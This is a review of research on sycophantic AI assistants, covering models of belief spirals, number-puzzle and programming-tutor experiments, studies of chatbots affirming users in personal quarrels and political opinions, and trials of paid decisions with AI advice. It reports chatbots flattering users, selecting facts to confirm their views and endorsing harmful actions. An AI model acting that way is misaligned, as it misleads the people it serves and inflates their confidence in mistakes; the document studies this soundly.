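The simulated user hears about the question only from the assistant, whereas real users can also ask a friend or look at the accounts of a bakery that closed. When a user is nearly certain of the false view, each reply from the truthful, always selective assistant moves them an average of 0.28 steps further into error, where a step is one multiplication by 1.5. An unfiltered fact moves them back by an average of 0.2 steps, so one outside fact for every reply would slow the spiral, and two would reverse it. This only works if the outside facts are unfiltered, and people who choose their own reading often prefer the side they already agree with.

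Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, examine outside evidence with a different kind of model, in which belief changes continuously and the user naturally tends to return to a stable view. The strength of the feedback is how much the assistant echoes the user multiplied by how much the user loves flattery. For a user with no initial leaning, weak feedback has no lasting effect. Past a critical strength, their belief settles at one of two extremes and is hard to shift. Strong, authentic evidence can still bring them back, but true evidence that the assistant selects to suit the user adds to the feedback. Ghosh and colleagues define an informed user as someone whom flattery hardly affects, so they assume that being informed protects users, which is what Chandra and colleagues set out to test.

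The simulated user also never leaves. With these settings, a catastrophic spiral needs at least 12 rounds. After eight rounds, the length of the live conversations in the study by Cheng and colleagues, a user who had heard only misleading facts would be 96% sure. A short experiment could therefore find only modest changes in belief even if the model were right about long conversations. Letting users leave could make spirals rarer, because people who get bored would leave before reaching 99%. It could also make spirals more common if users who meet disagreement leave first, because those who stay would be the ones the assistant is agreeing with.

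Allowing only two answers simplifies the mathematics, but it means that any evidence against one answer supports the other. In reality, someone who doubts that a bakery would succeed might conclude that a market stall would, or that nobody can predict such things. Batista and Griffiths's model allows any number of hypotheses. Neither model covers questions that may have no correct answer, such as whether it was fair to skip a friend's wedding, and neither includes the pleasure of being told you are right.

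In both models, the assistant responds to the user's current beliefs, and its earlier replies have no direct effect on its later ones. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, found a different pattern in real conversations. They fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A version where user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs better than one where the chatbot only echoed the user, which supports the idea of a feedback loop. But the largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages on its later ones, so a model without this influence may understate how long a spiral lasts. These results do not prove causation, because one message can predict another without causing it. The researchers recruited people through media contacts and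 a support group for those who felt chatbots had harmed them, so the logs cannot show how common such loops are.

Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist, so they argue that it should be no surprise if ordinary people are vulnerable too. This is persuasive for the informed user but less so for the naive one, who gives every reply the full weight that an impartial source would deserve. Someone who gives chatbots' replies less weight might multiply the odds by 1.2 for each misleading fact instead of 1.5, and would then need 26 net misleading facts to pass 99%, not 12. Giving replies too little weight would be a mistake with an impartial assistant, but it protects the user from a sycophantic one.

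The models show that a user can become certain of something false without being vain, careless or irrational, so someone who does so has not necessarily reasoned badly. Estimating how often this happens requires observing people, because the rate in a model depends on values the researchers chose. Chandra and colleagues say that they set theirs arbitrarily, within a plausible range, and that other values change the overall rates but not the pattern across conditions. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the useful information in AI advice generally outweighed its sycophancy. This is compatible with Chandra and colleagues' model, in which about 85% of naive users still end up believing the truth when the assistant always selects facts to please them but never lies.

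## Experiments on problems with a known answer

Batista and Griffiths tested their model on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle introduced by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960. The puzzle has a correct answer, so they could compare how sure participants became with how often they were right.

### Wason's number puzzle

In the original puzzle, participants learn that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule. They propose other sets of three numbers and hear whether each one fits. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by 2" typically tries 8-10-12, and it fits. But the rule is only that the numbers increase, so 8-10-12 fits even though the guess is wrong. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

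Trying 8-10-12 is positive testing, which is often sensible. If one food out of a hundred is giving you a rash, you learn more by eating the one you suspect than by eating one of the other 99. Positive testing goes wrong when the guess is narrower than the truth, as it is here. Every example of "even numbers going up by 2" is also an example of "increasing numbers", so the test can't fail, and the person mistakes repeated successes for strong evidence.

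An assistant that picks examples to fit the user's guess does the positive testing for them, so even a user who would have tried 1-2-3 on their own may never see that sequence.

### When the assistant picks the examples

In Batista and Griffiths's version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants couldn't propose their own numbers, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied them instead. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100. The first set was always 2-4-6, so their final answer rested on that set and only two from the chatbot.

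| Condition | What the assistant did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Used a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | Chose even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instruction on choosing numbers | 11.8% | Plotted, no figure stated |
| Confirming | Chose even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
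| Default | Ran the game, with no instruction on choosing numbers | 5.9% | +5.4 |

For example, a hypothetical participant sees 2-4-6, guesses that each number is 2 more than the last, and rates their confidence at 80. In the confirming condition, the assistant offers 8-10-12, which fits the guess, and the participant's confidence rises to 85. The next set, 20-22-24, also fits, and the participant finishes with a confidence of 90 even though the guess is wrong.

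In the disconfirming condition, the same person gets 2-8-14. That rules out steps of 2, so they switch to "the numbers go up in equal steps" and their confidence drops to 60. The assistant now has to disprove the new guess, so it offers 4-6-20. The person's final guess is "each number is bigger than the last", which is still wrong.

In the random condition, the second set might be 18-4-10, which rules out steps of 2, equal steps and increasing numbers. After 36-52-12, "they're all even" is one of the few simple ideas left, though the participant may well be less sure of it than of their first guess.

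The example suggests why random numbers might have worked better than numbers chosen to contradict people's guesses. Numbers that disprove one guess can still fit a similar one, whereas three different numbers in random order have only a one in six chance of being in increasing order at all. So an assistant that contradicts its users isn't necessarily giving them the most useful information.

The default group probably ended up more confident than the random group, although fewer of its members were right (6%, compared with about 30%). Confidence was rated from 0 to 100, so if the random group's average fell by 56.8 points, it must have started at 57 or higher and ended at 43 or lower. The default group saw the same first set, so its average probably started about as high, which would put its final average at 62 or more.

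Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in the confirming condition and fell by 15.8 in the disconfirming one (d = 1.02). Together with the overall average, this implies that the few people who did find the rule in the disconfirming condition lost roughly 50 points of confidence, ending up less sure of the right answer than they had been of their first, wrong guess.

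### How much the puzzle experiment can establish

The evidence on discovery is weaker than the evidence on confidence. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming examples than with disconfirming ones. The gap was 5.7 percentage points in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.5 points in that direction to 2.9 in the other. The default model did significantly worse than the disconfirming assistant, but only on a one-sided test. The large gap, 5.9% against 29.5%, came from an exploratory comparison and is too large to explain by chance, with an interval of about 13 to 34 points.

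People also dropped out at different rates. In the random condition, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. The most confused people may have left because they were told only surprising numbers, which would raise the success rate among those who stayed. But this can't explain the main result. Even if a fifth of the random group had left without answering and all of them would have failed, the group's success rate would be about 24%, still four times the default group's.

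Marking was strict, so "even numbers going up" counted as wrong even though it is half of the answer. The puzzle was also abstract, and the result had no consequences for participants. They also couldn't test numbers themselves, which is the obvious thing to do when an assistant's examples all look alike.

It is less clear whether the default model was sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths argue that it behaved like the confirming assistant because the results in the two conditions were statistically equivalent. But their equivalence margin for discovery rates was 11.9 percentage points, so rates of 5.9% and 17% would count as equivalent. They also infer the similarity from participants' results, and do not report how often the default model's numbers fitted participants' guesses.

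If the model did favour examples that fit the user's guess, it may have been following the game's instructions. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may take a stated guess as a request to verify it. The result from the agreeable condition slightly supports this explanation. If flattery were the problem, an assistant instructed to flatter should have done at least as much damage as the default model, yet twice as many of its users found the rule. With about 100 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

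The cause makes no difference to the user, and under Li and colleagues' definition, a reply that moves towards the user's guess and leaves out a correction they needed is sycophantic whatever produced it. But the cause matters to developers, because making a model less complimentary would not change which examples it picks.

### Novices with wrong ideas

*Invisible Saboteurs* used a practical task rather than an abstract puzzle. Twenty-four undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning, in which programs learn from data to make predictions, had to repair two programs that predicted badly. One identified people with high incomes and the other judged the quality of wine, and the researchers had planted four errors in each. In the income data, for instance, one group outnumbered the other ten to one, so the program could look accurate while missing most of the smaller group.

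Every student used both chatbots, one for each program, and the researchers balanced the order across students. Before starting, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong. They then had 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot, and the researchers encouraged them to start with their own ideas instead of asking what the problem was.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Another model, hidden from the student, had the solutions, identified the student's mistaken beliefs and passed this information to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot was instructed to validate the student anyway. The other, here called the corrective chatbot, had no such instruction and mostly corrected the mistakes. On 80 questions that contained a mistake, a language model judged the sycophantic chatbot's reply more validating 90% of the time and the corrective chatbot's reply more accurate 68% of the time. On 80 questions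 without a mistake, the two did not differ significantly.

One of the mistaken questions was how to fix underfitting in the income program. A program underfits when it has learned too little from its data. This one was overfitting, meaning it had learned the quirks of its examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Advice that takes the question at face value would make the program more complex when it should be simpler.

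The researchers scored each repaired program on data it hadn't seen, with 0 for the faulty version and 100 for a version with all the errors fixed. Students averaged 49 with the corrective chatbot and 5 with the sycophantic one, which was not significantly above 0. Scores with the sycophantic chatbot varied so widely (a standard deviation of 63) that some students must have made the program worse.

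The students put mistaken ideas to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both to a similar degree, but the chatbots responded differently. With the sycophantic chatbot, students spent 47% of their working time over-relying on it, compared with 3% with the corrective one. One student asked about a mistaken idea, received irrelevant code that confirmed it, and spent several more exchanges trying to get the code to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", the student said afterwards.

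That comparison partly follows from how the researchers defined over-reliance. They counted it only when a student asked a question containing a mistake, the chatbot confirmed the mistake, and the student made a bad decision based on the reply. A chatbot that corrects mistakes will rarely meet the second condition. The program scores don't depend on this definition. Correction did not always work. Another student insisted that the income program couldn't be overfitting because it used only six kinds of information. The corrective chatbot said it could be, but the student ignored the reply and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

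Students rated 12 statements about the program before and after the chat, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). When students started out wrong, the corrective chatbot moved them significantly towards the truth, but the sycophantic one did not. When they started out right, neither chatbot significantly changed their confidence. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so correction helped mainly by changing how strongly students held their beliefs.

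*Invisible Saboteurs* concludes that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but its data fit better with the sycophantic chatbot leaving them unchanged. In the number puzzle, by contrast, people with wrong answers became more confident. With only 24 students, *Invisible Saboteurs* could have missed a moderate rise in confidence.

The 44-point gap in program scores probably overstates how much sycophancy harms a typical user. Few assistants have the solutions available when they correct someone, and the researchers acknowledge that providing them may have amplified the effect. In their pilot studies, people who asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" got similar help from both chatbots. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it cannot establish whether the sycophantic chatbot was worse than no chatbot. Most students did not notice that the sycophantic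 chatbot was agreeing with them too much.

### Agreement with right answers and with wrong ones

An assistant's agreement is good evidence that an answer is right only if the assistant agrees more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a trial that varies how often an AI agrees with wrong answers. They plan to have 800 American adults answer 30 multiple-choice questions each and see an AI answer after every one. The AI will agree with 75% of right answers for everyone, but with 25% of wrong answers for half the participants and 45% for the rest.

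Suppose someone is 50% sure of an answer and the AI agrees. If the AI agrees with 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, they should now be 75% sure (75 / (75 + 25)). If it instead agrees with 45% of wrong answers, they should be only 62.5% sure (75 / (75 + 45)). Someone who mistakes the second AI for the first will be 12.5 points too confident whenever it agrees. They can't tell which of the answers it agrees with are wrong, so their confidence should rise by the same amount for right and wrong answers.

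The design keeps the AI's accuracy almost the same for both groups, so any difference between them should come from agreement. Afterwards, participants predict their score on ten more questions, and the gap between their predicted and actual scores measures their calibration. Neither the number puzzle nor the programming task separated agreement from accuracy in this way.

Other experiments on AI advice suggest that confidence rises largely regardless of accuracy, although none used an assistant built to flatter. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, however accurate they were. The effect continued when they then made decisions alone. An assistant that agrees enthusiastically could raise users' confidence in the same way.

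Expertise may not prevent this. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on using AI for self-diagnosis, describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect known as false confirmation. Time pressure weakened the effect.

Assistants usually give reasons when they agree, and reasons can raise confidence on their own. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students solve visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37% to 50% but barely changed their confidence. Seeing an explanation of that answer raised their confidence from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, with little change in accuracy. Explanations were more useful when other students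 answered verbal logic questions. Those who saw an AI explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. Perhaps people can check a verbal argument more easily than a verbal description of a visual pattern. Even with explanations, the students answering logic questions corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

People could learn to discount an assistant if they could tell over time that it was endorsing their mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests this, although its aim was to study persuasion. Students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, and discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. Of the first four they discussed, they had confidently got two right and two wrong.

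For some students, the assistant argued for the correct answer all four times, so it agreed with them only when they were right. For others, it argued for the wrong answer all four times, so it agreed with them only when they were wrong. On the fifth question it disagreed with every student, and the researchers recorded how often the students gave in.

When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% gave in to the assistant that had always been right and 61% to the one that had always been wrong. In a second experiment, students did not get this feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%. An assistant that had backed only students' mistakes and disputed only their correct answers had as much influence as one that had done the opposite.

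Students had been unsure of their answer to that fifth question, which made them easy to sway. A third experiment used a question that each student had got right with about 95% confidence, and had the assistant argue for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students gave in to the previously reliable assistant and 21% to the unreliable one. Without feedback, 38% gave in to the reliable assistant and 48% to the unreliable one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

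Jones and colleagues discuss an earlier finding by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) that may explain why feedback matters so much. People who don't learn the correct answers seem to judge an adviser partly by whether it confidently agrees with them. This works if their own answers are usually right. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, both assistants agreed with students half the time, so students couldn't use agreement to tell which was reliable. Judged this way, a sycophantic assistant would seem reliable to every user, including those who are wrong most often and so have the least reason to trust it.

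Knowing the subject gave some protection. Across the four experiments, participants who were right became harder to talk out of their answer as their confidence rose, while confidence made less difference to those who were wrong. This helps when an assistant disputes a user's correct answer, but not when it agrees with a mistake, because the user then has no disagreement to resist.

People can become overconfident without giving worse answers. Conlon and Schwardmann paid participants to do tasks with correct answers, and chatting with a more sycophantic model made them more certain but did not increase their errors.

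## Single conversations about personal conflicts and politics

Family quarrels and arguments about gun laws have no correct answer, so researchers measure how much an assistant influences people instead of counting people's mistakes. There have been two large sets of experiments. Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts with 2,405 people (*Science*, March 2026), and Rathje and colleagues studied political opinions with 3,285 people (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). In both, people were surer of themselves after a brief exchange with an affirming chatbot than after one with a chatbot that disputed their view.

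### How often chatbots take the user's side

Before experimenting on people, Cheng and colleagues tested how readily 11 language models endorse what a user has done. They gave the models 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing something potentially harmful, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. One forum poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The top commenter explained that parks don't provide bins because visitors are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

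The paper's summary states that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49 is a gap in percentage points, and it matches the average of the gaps for the three collections, which were 48, 51 and 47. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* takes it to mean that a model is 49% more likely than a person to affirm the user. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position, so a model 49% more likely to do so would endorse it in 58%. The models' actual rates, which Cheng and colleagues list in the appendix to an earlier version, averaged 87% and ranged from 77% to 94%. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, a gap of 48 percentage points.

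On the forum posts, people's rate is 0% only because the researchers picked posts on which the verdict had gone against the poster. The models' rate of 51% is close to chance, because they had to give one of two verdicts and a model choosing at random would have sided with the poster half the time. When the models could answer freely, they sided with the poster in 56% of cases. For the harmful statements, the 47% is the models' average, with no human rate for comparison, and individual models ranged from 22% to 71%.

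The requests for advice allow the best comparison between models and people, but the endorsement rate counts only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly criticised what the user did. More than half of each model's replies did neither, as did 68% of people's. Across all replies, people endorsed the user 12% of the time and criticised them 19% of the time. Depending on the model, the AI replies endorsed the user 11% to 40% of the time and criticised them 2% to 7% of the time. The most consistent difference is that the models criticised users less often than people did. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

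Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to Science, accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but questions how the researchers measured what people do. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes the objection that highly rated online comments and expert replies may not reflect ordinary social life, where people are also likely to flatter each other. The guest who skipped a friend's wedding, for example, would probably get a gentler response from a sister than from strangers on a forum.

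In their reply to the letter, Cheng and colleagues say the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They chose outsiders with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as neutral and objective, and they got similar results when paid online workers did the judging. They accept that nobody knows whether a comparison with friends would narrow or widen the gap. The choice of comparison matters for estimating what chatbots add to the advice people already get, but it matters less for the experiments on people, which compare one assistant with another.

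### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues preregistered three experiments (studies 2a, 2b and 3). For the first two, they picked four forum posts in which forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. In one, a couple announce a pregnancy at a family Christmas at the home of a brother whose wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. In another, a 15-year-old tells her mother in front of the family that her aunt actually raised her.

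Each participant imagined being the poster and read one reply. In the sycophantic condition, the reply was GPT-4o's own and told the expectant parent that they had handled the situation as cautiously as they could. In the challenging condition, which the paper calls non-sycophantic, the reply made the arguments of the forum's top comment in GPT-4o's style and told the same parent that the announcement showed a lack of consideration. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the story. They also rated how right their own behaviour had been and how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. Repair intention is the average of the last three ratings.

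Study 2a also varied the tone. Half the replies were neutral and half were warm and chatty, with openings such as "Hey there". In study 2b all the replies were neutral, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written them.

In study 3, participants talked about a real conflict of their own. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and turned away 881 who had never experienced anything very similar to any of four example conflicts, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner or leaving a sibling out of a small party. The rest chatted with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers gave it hidden instructions to see the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. In both conditions, they also told it not to suggest an apology, or any other action, unless the user asked about one.

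The table gives the difference that the sycophantic assistant made compared with the challenging one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Study | People | Task | Perceived rightness | Repair intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral reply | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| 2b | 801 | Imagined conflict, reply credited to an AI or a person | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
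| 3 | 800 | Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

All six differences remain statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes. In study 3, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.81 to 1.26 for perceived rightness and −0.75 to −0.22 for repair intention. If the two groups were equal in size, these intervals imply effect sizes of roughly d = 0.6 and d = 0.3.

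The effects are much smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, mainly because people with real conflicts rated themselves as more in the right after talking to the challenging assistant. Average perceived rightness after that assistant was about 3.3 in study 2a and 3.6 in study 2b, where people imagined a stranger's behaviour as their own and readily accepted that it had been wrong. In study 3, where the conflicts were real, the average was about 4.2, slightly above the scale's midpoint, even though the assistant had spent eight rounds treating the person's behaviour as unacceptable. After the sycophantic assistant, the average was between about 5.1 and 5.3 in all three studies. The studies had no neutral condition or no-AI control, so they cannot separate the effect of affirmation from that of criticism.

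Study 3 is the closest to ordinary use, but the researchers chose minor conflicts in which a reasonable person could side with either party. Some participants who felt they had been right after the sycophantic chat presumably had been, and the challenging assistant presumably persuaded some blameless people to doubt themselves. The experiment shows that an assistant's verdict changes what people think of their own conduct, but not how often the change was for the worse.

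### What people wrote, and what made no difference

The messages that participants wrote to the other person are the closest these experiments come to measuring behaviour. In the challenging condition, 75% of the messages included an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. The gap is large, and writing a message takes more effort than giving a rating. However, participants were writing to a character in a story, and the researchers had asked them to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong. Anyone who had decided they were wrong would almost have to admit fault to follow that instruction, so the messages partly measure perceived rightness again. Cheng and colleagues also call this analysis exploratory.

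The tone of the reply had no significant effect on perceived rightness or repair intention. In study 2a, a warm tone changed the effect of sycophancy on perceived rightness by −0.07 points (confidence interval −0.51 to 0.38). Tone could therefore make a difference of up to about half a point, compared with about two points for the verdict itself. Cheng and colleagues conclude that making a chatbot sound less friendly would probably not reduce its influence.

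Study 3 is more informative about sympathy for the user's feelings, which differs from a friendly tone, because both assistants were instructed to be empathic and to acknowledge those feelings where appropriate. If the assistants followed these instructions, the effects came mainly from their verdict on whether the user was right. This supports the distinction between feeling understood and being told you were right, which earlier psychology had left unresolved.

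In study 2b, the reply's influence also did not differ significantly between participants who thought a person had written it and those who thought an AI had. But when participants thought a person had written it, they rated the same text 0.64 points higher for quality and gave its source 1.09 points more moral trust, which covers qualities such as truthfulness and integrity. Lower trust in the AI therefore did not noticeably protect people from its influence. In the same experiment, people who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by sycophancy.

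### Whether people lose sight of the other person

Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophantic replies work by keeping users focused on themselves. In the live chats, another model labelled whether each of the assistant's messages raised the other person's point of view, and two human annotators checked a sample of the labels. Fewer than 10% of the sycophantic assistant's messages raised it. The challenging assistant raised it far more often, and also mentioned the other person more often in most rounds. If nobody reminds the wedding guest that the couple had one day's notice, the guest may never consider what that was like for them and may therefore see nothing to apologise for.

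This is plausible, but the evidence concerns what the assistant wrote, not what participants thought. An assistant that argues that the user behaved badly will also naturally bring up the person who suffered for it, so the verdict alone could explain the result. A better test would keep the verdict the same and vary only whether the reply mentions the other person's view.

Ibrahim and colleagues had found that people who used a sycophantic assistant for three weeks became less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one. In a preregistered study of 1,099 people, they tested whether this was because the assistant had given users a worse opinion of the people they were in conflict with. It apparently had not, since after a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and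 they were no less inclined to take the other person's perspective.

The neutral assistant was meant to present several perspectives, so its replies should have raised the other person's side more often than the sycophantic assistant's did. If leaving that side out makes people forget about it, the effect should have appeared in this study, unless it is small. With two equal groups, a study of this size would usually detect an effect of about d = 0.17 or larger, but could easily miss a smaller one.

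The result does not contradict the main findings of Cheng and colleagues, because they measured something else and used an assistant that told people they were wrong as the comparison. For example, a wedding guest can become surer that going on the trip was fine without deciding that the friend is unreasonable to be hurt. But the study of 1,099 people does weaken the proposed explanation, and with it the idea that one affirming conversation turns people against each other.

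### Trusting the assistant that takes your side

Participants in all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the assistant that sided with them. They rated the quality of its replies 9% to 15% higher. In studies 2a and 3, they also rated it 6% to 8% higher on performance trust (how capable and dependable it seems) and 6% to 9% higher on moral trust. They rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

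In study 3 these differences were between 0.43 and 0.61 points, or roughly d = 0.3, about half the size of the effect on perceived rightness. People rated the sycophantic assistant higher, but the differences imply that they still gave the challenging one about 5 out of 7 for quality, even though it had just told them that they had behaved badly.

In study 2a, participants rated the sycophantic reply about 0.6 points higher on moral trust than the challenging one when both were neutral in tone, but almost no higher when both were warm. This difference between the neutral and warm conditions was only just statistically significant. People may be quicker to suspect flattery when agreement comes with friendly chat, or more willing to accept kindly worded criticism, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

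Cheng and colleagues argue that these preferences give developers a reason to keep their products sycophantic. People return to an assistant that affirms them, and training on users' ratings then makes it more affirming. The researchers doubt market forces will correct this, and propose that regulators require developers to test models for sycophancy before releasing them.

The first step of that argument is weaker than it looks, because the experiments compared the sycophantic model with an assistant instructed to condemn whatever the user had done, which no company is likely to sell. A developer choosing between a sycophantic model and a balanced one needs to know how users would rate those two, and the experiments did not test this.

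The researchers also tested whether the sycophantic condition resembled real products. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations up to each point, with no instructions about taking sides, and recorded what the models wrote next. Both models' rates of endorsing the user's actions were much closer to the sycophantic assistant's than to the challenging one's. The earlier messages may have influenced these replies, so they don't show exactly how the models would have behaved from the start. Still, the result suggests that the sycophantic condition did not exaggerate the behaviour of the chatbots people were using in 2025.

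### Political opinions

Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments, which Hedrih describes, to test whether affirmation has similar effects on people's politics. The first, on gun control, had 1,083 participants and used GPT-4o. It had four conditions: sycophantic, challenging, default and a control chat about pets. The second, with 1,019 participants, kept these conditions but used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans for each experiment, and participants rated their opinion and their certainty before and after the chat.

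Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people's views made their opinions more moderate and less certain, though this result is less settled than the first. The abstract of the three-experiment paper states that these chatbots reduced extremity, whereas Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, a news digest, reports that they did not.

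According to Particle.news, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbots became more extreme and more certain than both the control group and those who talked to the default chatbots. The results for the sycophantic chatbots therefore probably overstate how much an ordinary chatbot affects political opinions. In personal conflicts, by contrast, GPT-4o without instructions was already about as affirming as the sycophantic assistant. Perhaps the default models were more even-handed about gun control than about a user's behaviour towards a sibling.

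A more extreme view may still be justified. Someone who hears three sound arguments for a policy has some reason to become surer of it, and there is no agreed standard for how sure they should be. The clearest sign of unjustified confidence in these experiments is in how participants rated themselves against the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves higher. A short chat about immigration contains almost no evidence about how a person's empathy compares with other people's, so it is hard to see what could have justified the higher ratings.

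### One-sided facts and validation

A sycophantic chatbot that discusses politics usually tells users that their view is reasonable and also supplies facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated these two behaviours in their third experiment. They dropped the default condition and split the sycophantic and challenging conditions each in half. In one half, the chatbot provided facts about the subject, and in the other it only validated or disputed the participant's view.

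A chatbot that gave facts might tell a supporter of gun control about research linking stricter laws to fewer deaths and leave out research that found no link. One that gave no facts might call the user's concern for public safety admirable and say that their position makes sense. The changes in extremity and certainty came mainly from the one-sided facts, and the enjoyment came from the validation.

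This fits the mathematical models and the number puzzle, in which an assistant's choice of facts or examples could mislead people without any flattery. If a developer removed a chatbot's compliments but left its choice of facts unchanged, the chatbot would probably be less pleasant but hardly less persuasive. Users' ratings would not reveal the problem either, because enjoyment depends mostly on validation, which is not what changes their opinions.

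The finding is harder to reconcile with the experiments on quarrels, in which the assistant had a large effect even though it had no facts to offer beyond what the user had told it. One possible explanation is that people treat a verdict on a quarrel as evidence. People who ask whether they treated a friend badly want to know how their behaviour looks to an outsider, and "you were not in the wrong" appears to tell them, whereas "your view on healthcare makes sense" contains no information about healthcare. If this is right, validation should change people's minds most on questions where an outside opinion is the only evidence they can get. Neither research team has tested this.

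Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the challenging ones and chose to interact with them more often. They also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, although the researchers had instructed each kind to respond in a set way whatever the participant's opinion was. People seem to have judged bias partly by whether the chatbot agreed with them, much as people who get no feedback seem to judge an adviser's reliability.

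Cheng and colleagues found a weaker version of this. In comments written after the live chats, 7% of participants in the sycophantic condition and 8% in the challenging condition described the assistant as objective, fair or unbiased, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result may be weaker because participants volunteered these remarks, whereas Rathje and colleagues asked about bias directly. People may also be quicker to see bias in a chatbot that disputes their politics than in one that criticises how they treated a friend. Participants in neither set of experiments regarded the sycophantic assistant as more biased.

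## Paid decisions with and without AI advice

Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's decisions, most of them with money at stake, whereas the experiments on quarrels and politics measured opinions and intentions. Participants made some decisions alone and others after talking to a chatbot. The default chatbot was sycophantic, but on average it moved people away from the choice they had first leaned towards.

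### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann took their 30 tasks from earlier work by Enke and colleagues (2025), so they could not pick tasks that suited a particular result. They class seven tasks, such as working out a tax bill, as objective. The other 23 are subjective, such as splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, or deciding how much to give a stranger. Choices in 24 of the tasks could affect real payments.

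Each of 1,510 American adults did ten tasks. For each one, they read a description, then clicked one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning. In the no-AI control, they went straight to the decision. In the other two conditions, they first chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for two and a half to four minutes. In the default condition, the model's only instruction was to have a friendly, concise conversation. The more sycophantic condition added a sentence instructing the model to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Everyone did three or four tasks in each condition.

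The chat opened with a ready-made message stating what the participant was inclined to do, and 86% of participants sent it unedited, so the chatbot nearly always had this information.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers used another model to check each conversation against a list of arguments for and against each choice. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the arguments it raised favoured that leaning. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the figures were 59 points and 77%.

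### What counts as polarisation

Conlon and Schwardmann define polarisation as the gap between the average final choices of people who first leaned one way and people who first leaned the other. A chat polarises choices if it makes that gap wider than it is without a chat.

One task is a version of the dictator game. The participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers double whatever the participant sends, but the money has a 10% chance of being lost on the way. The participant chooses between two buttons, "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". The amounts below are invented.

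| Condition | Leaned towards sending a lot | Leaned towards sending little | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $2.00 | $0.80 | $1.20 |
| Default chat | $1.90 | $0.90 | $1.00 |
| More sycophantic chat | $1.98 | $0.82 | $1.16 |

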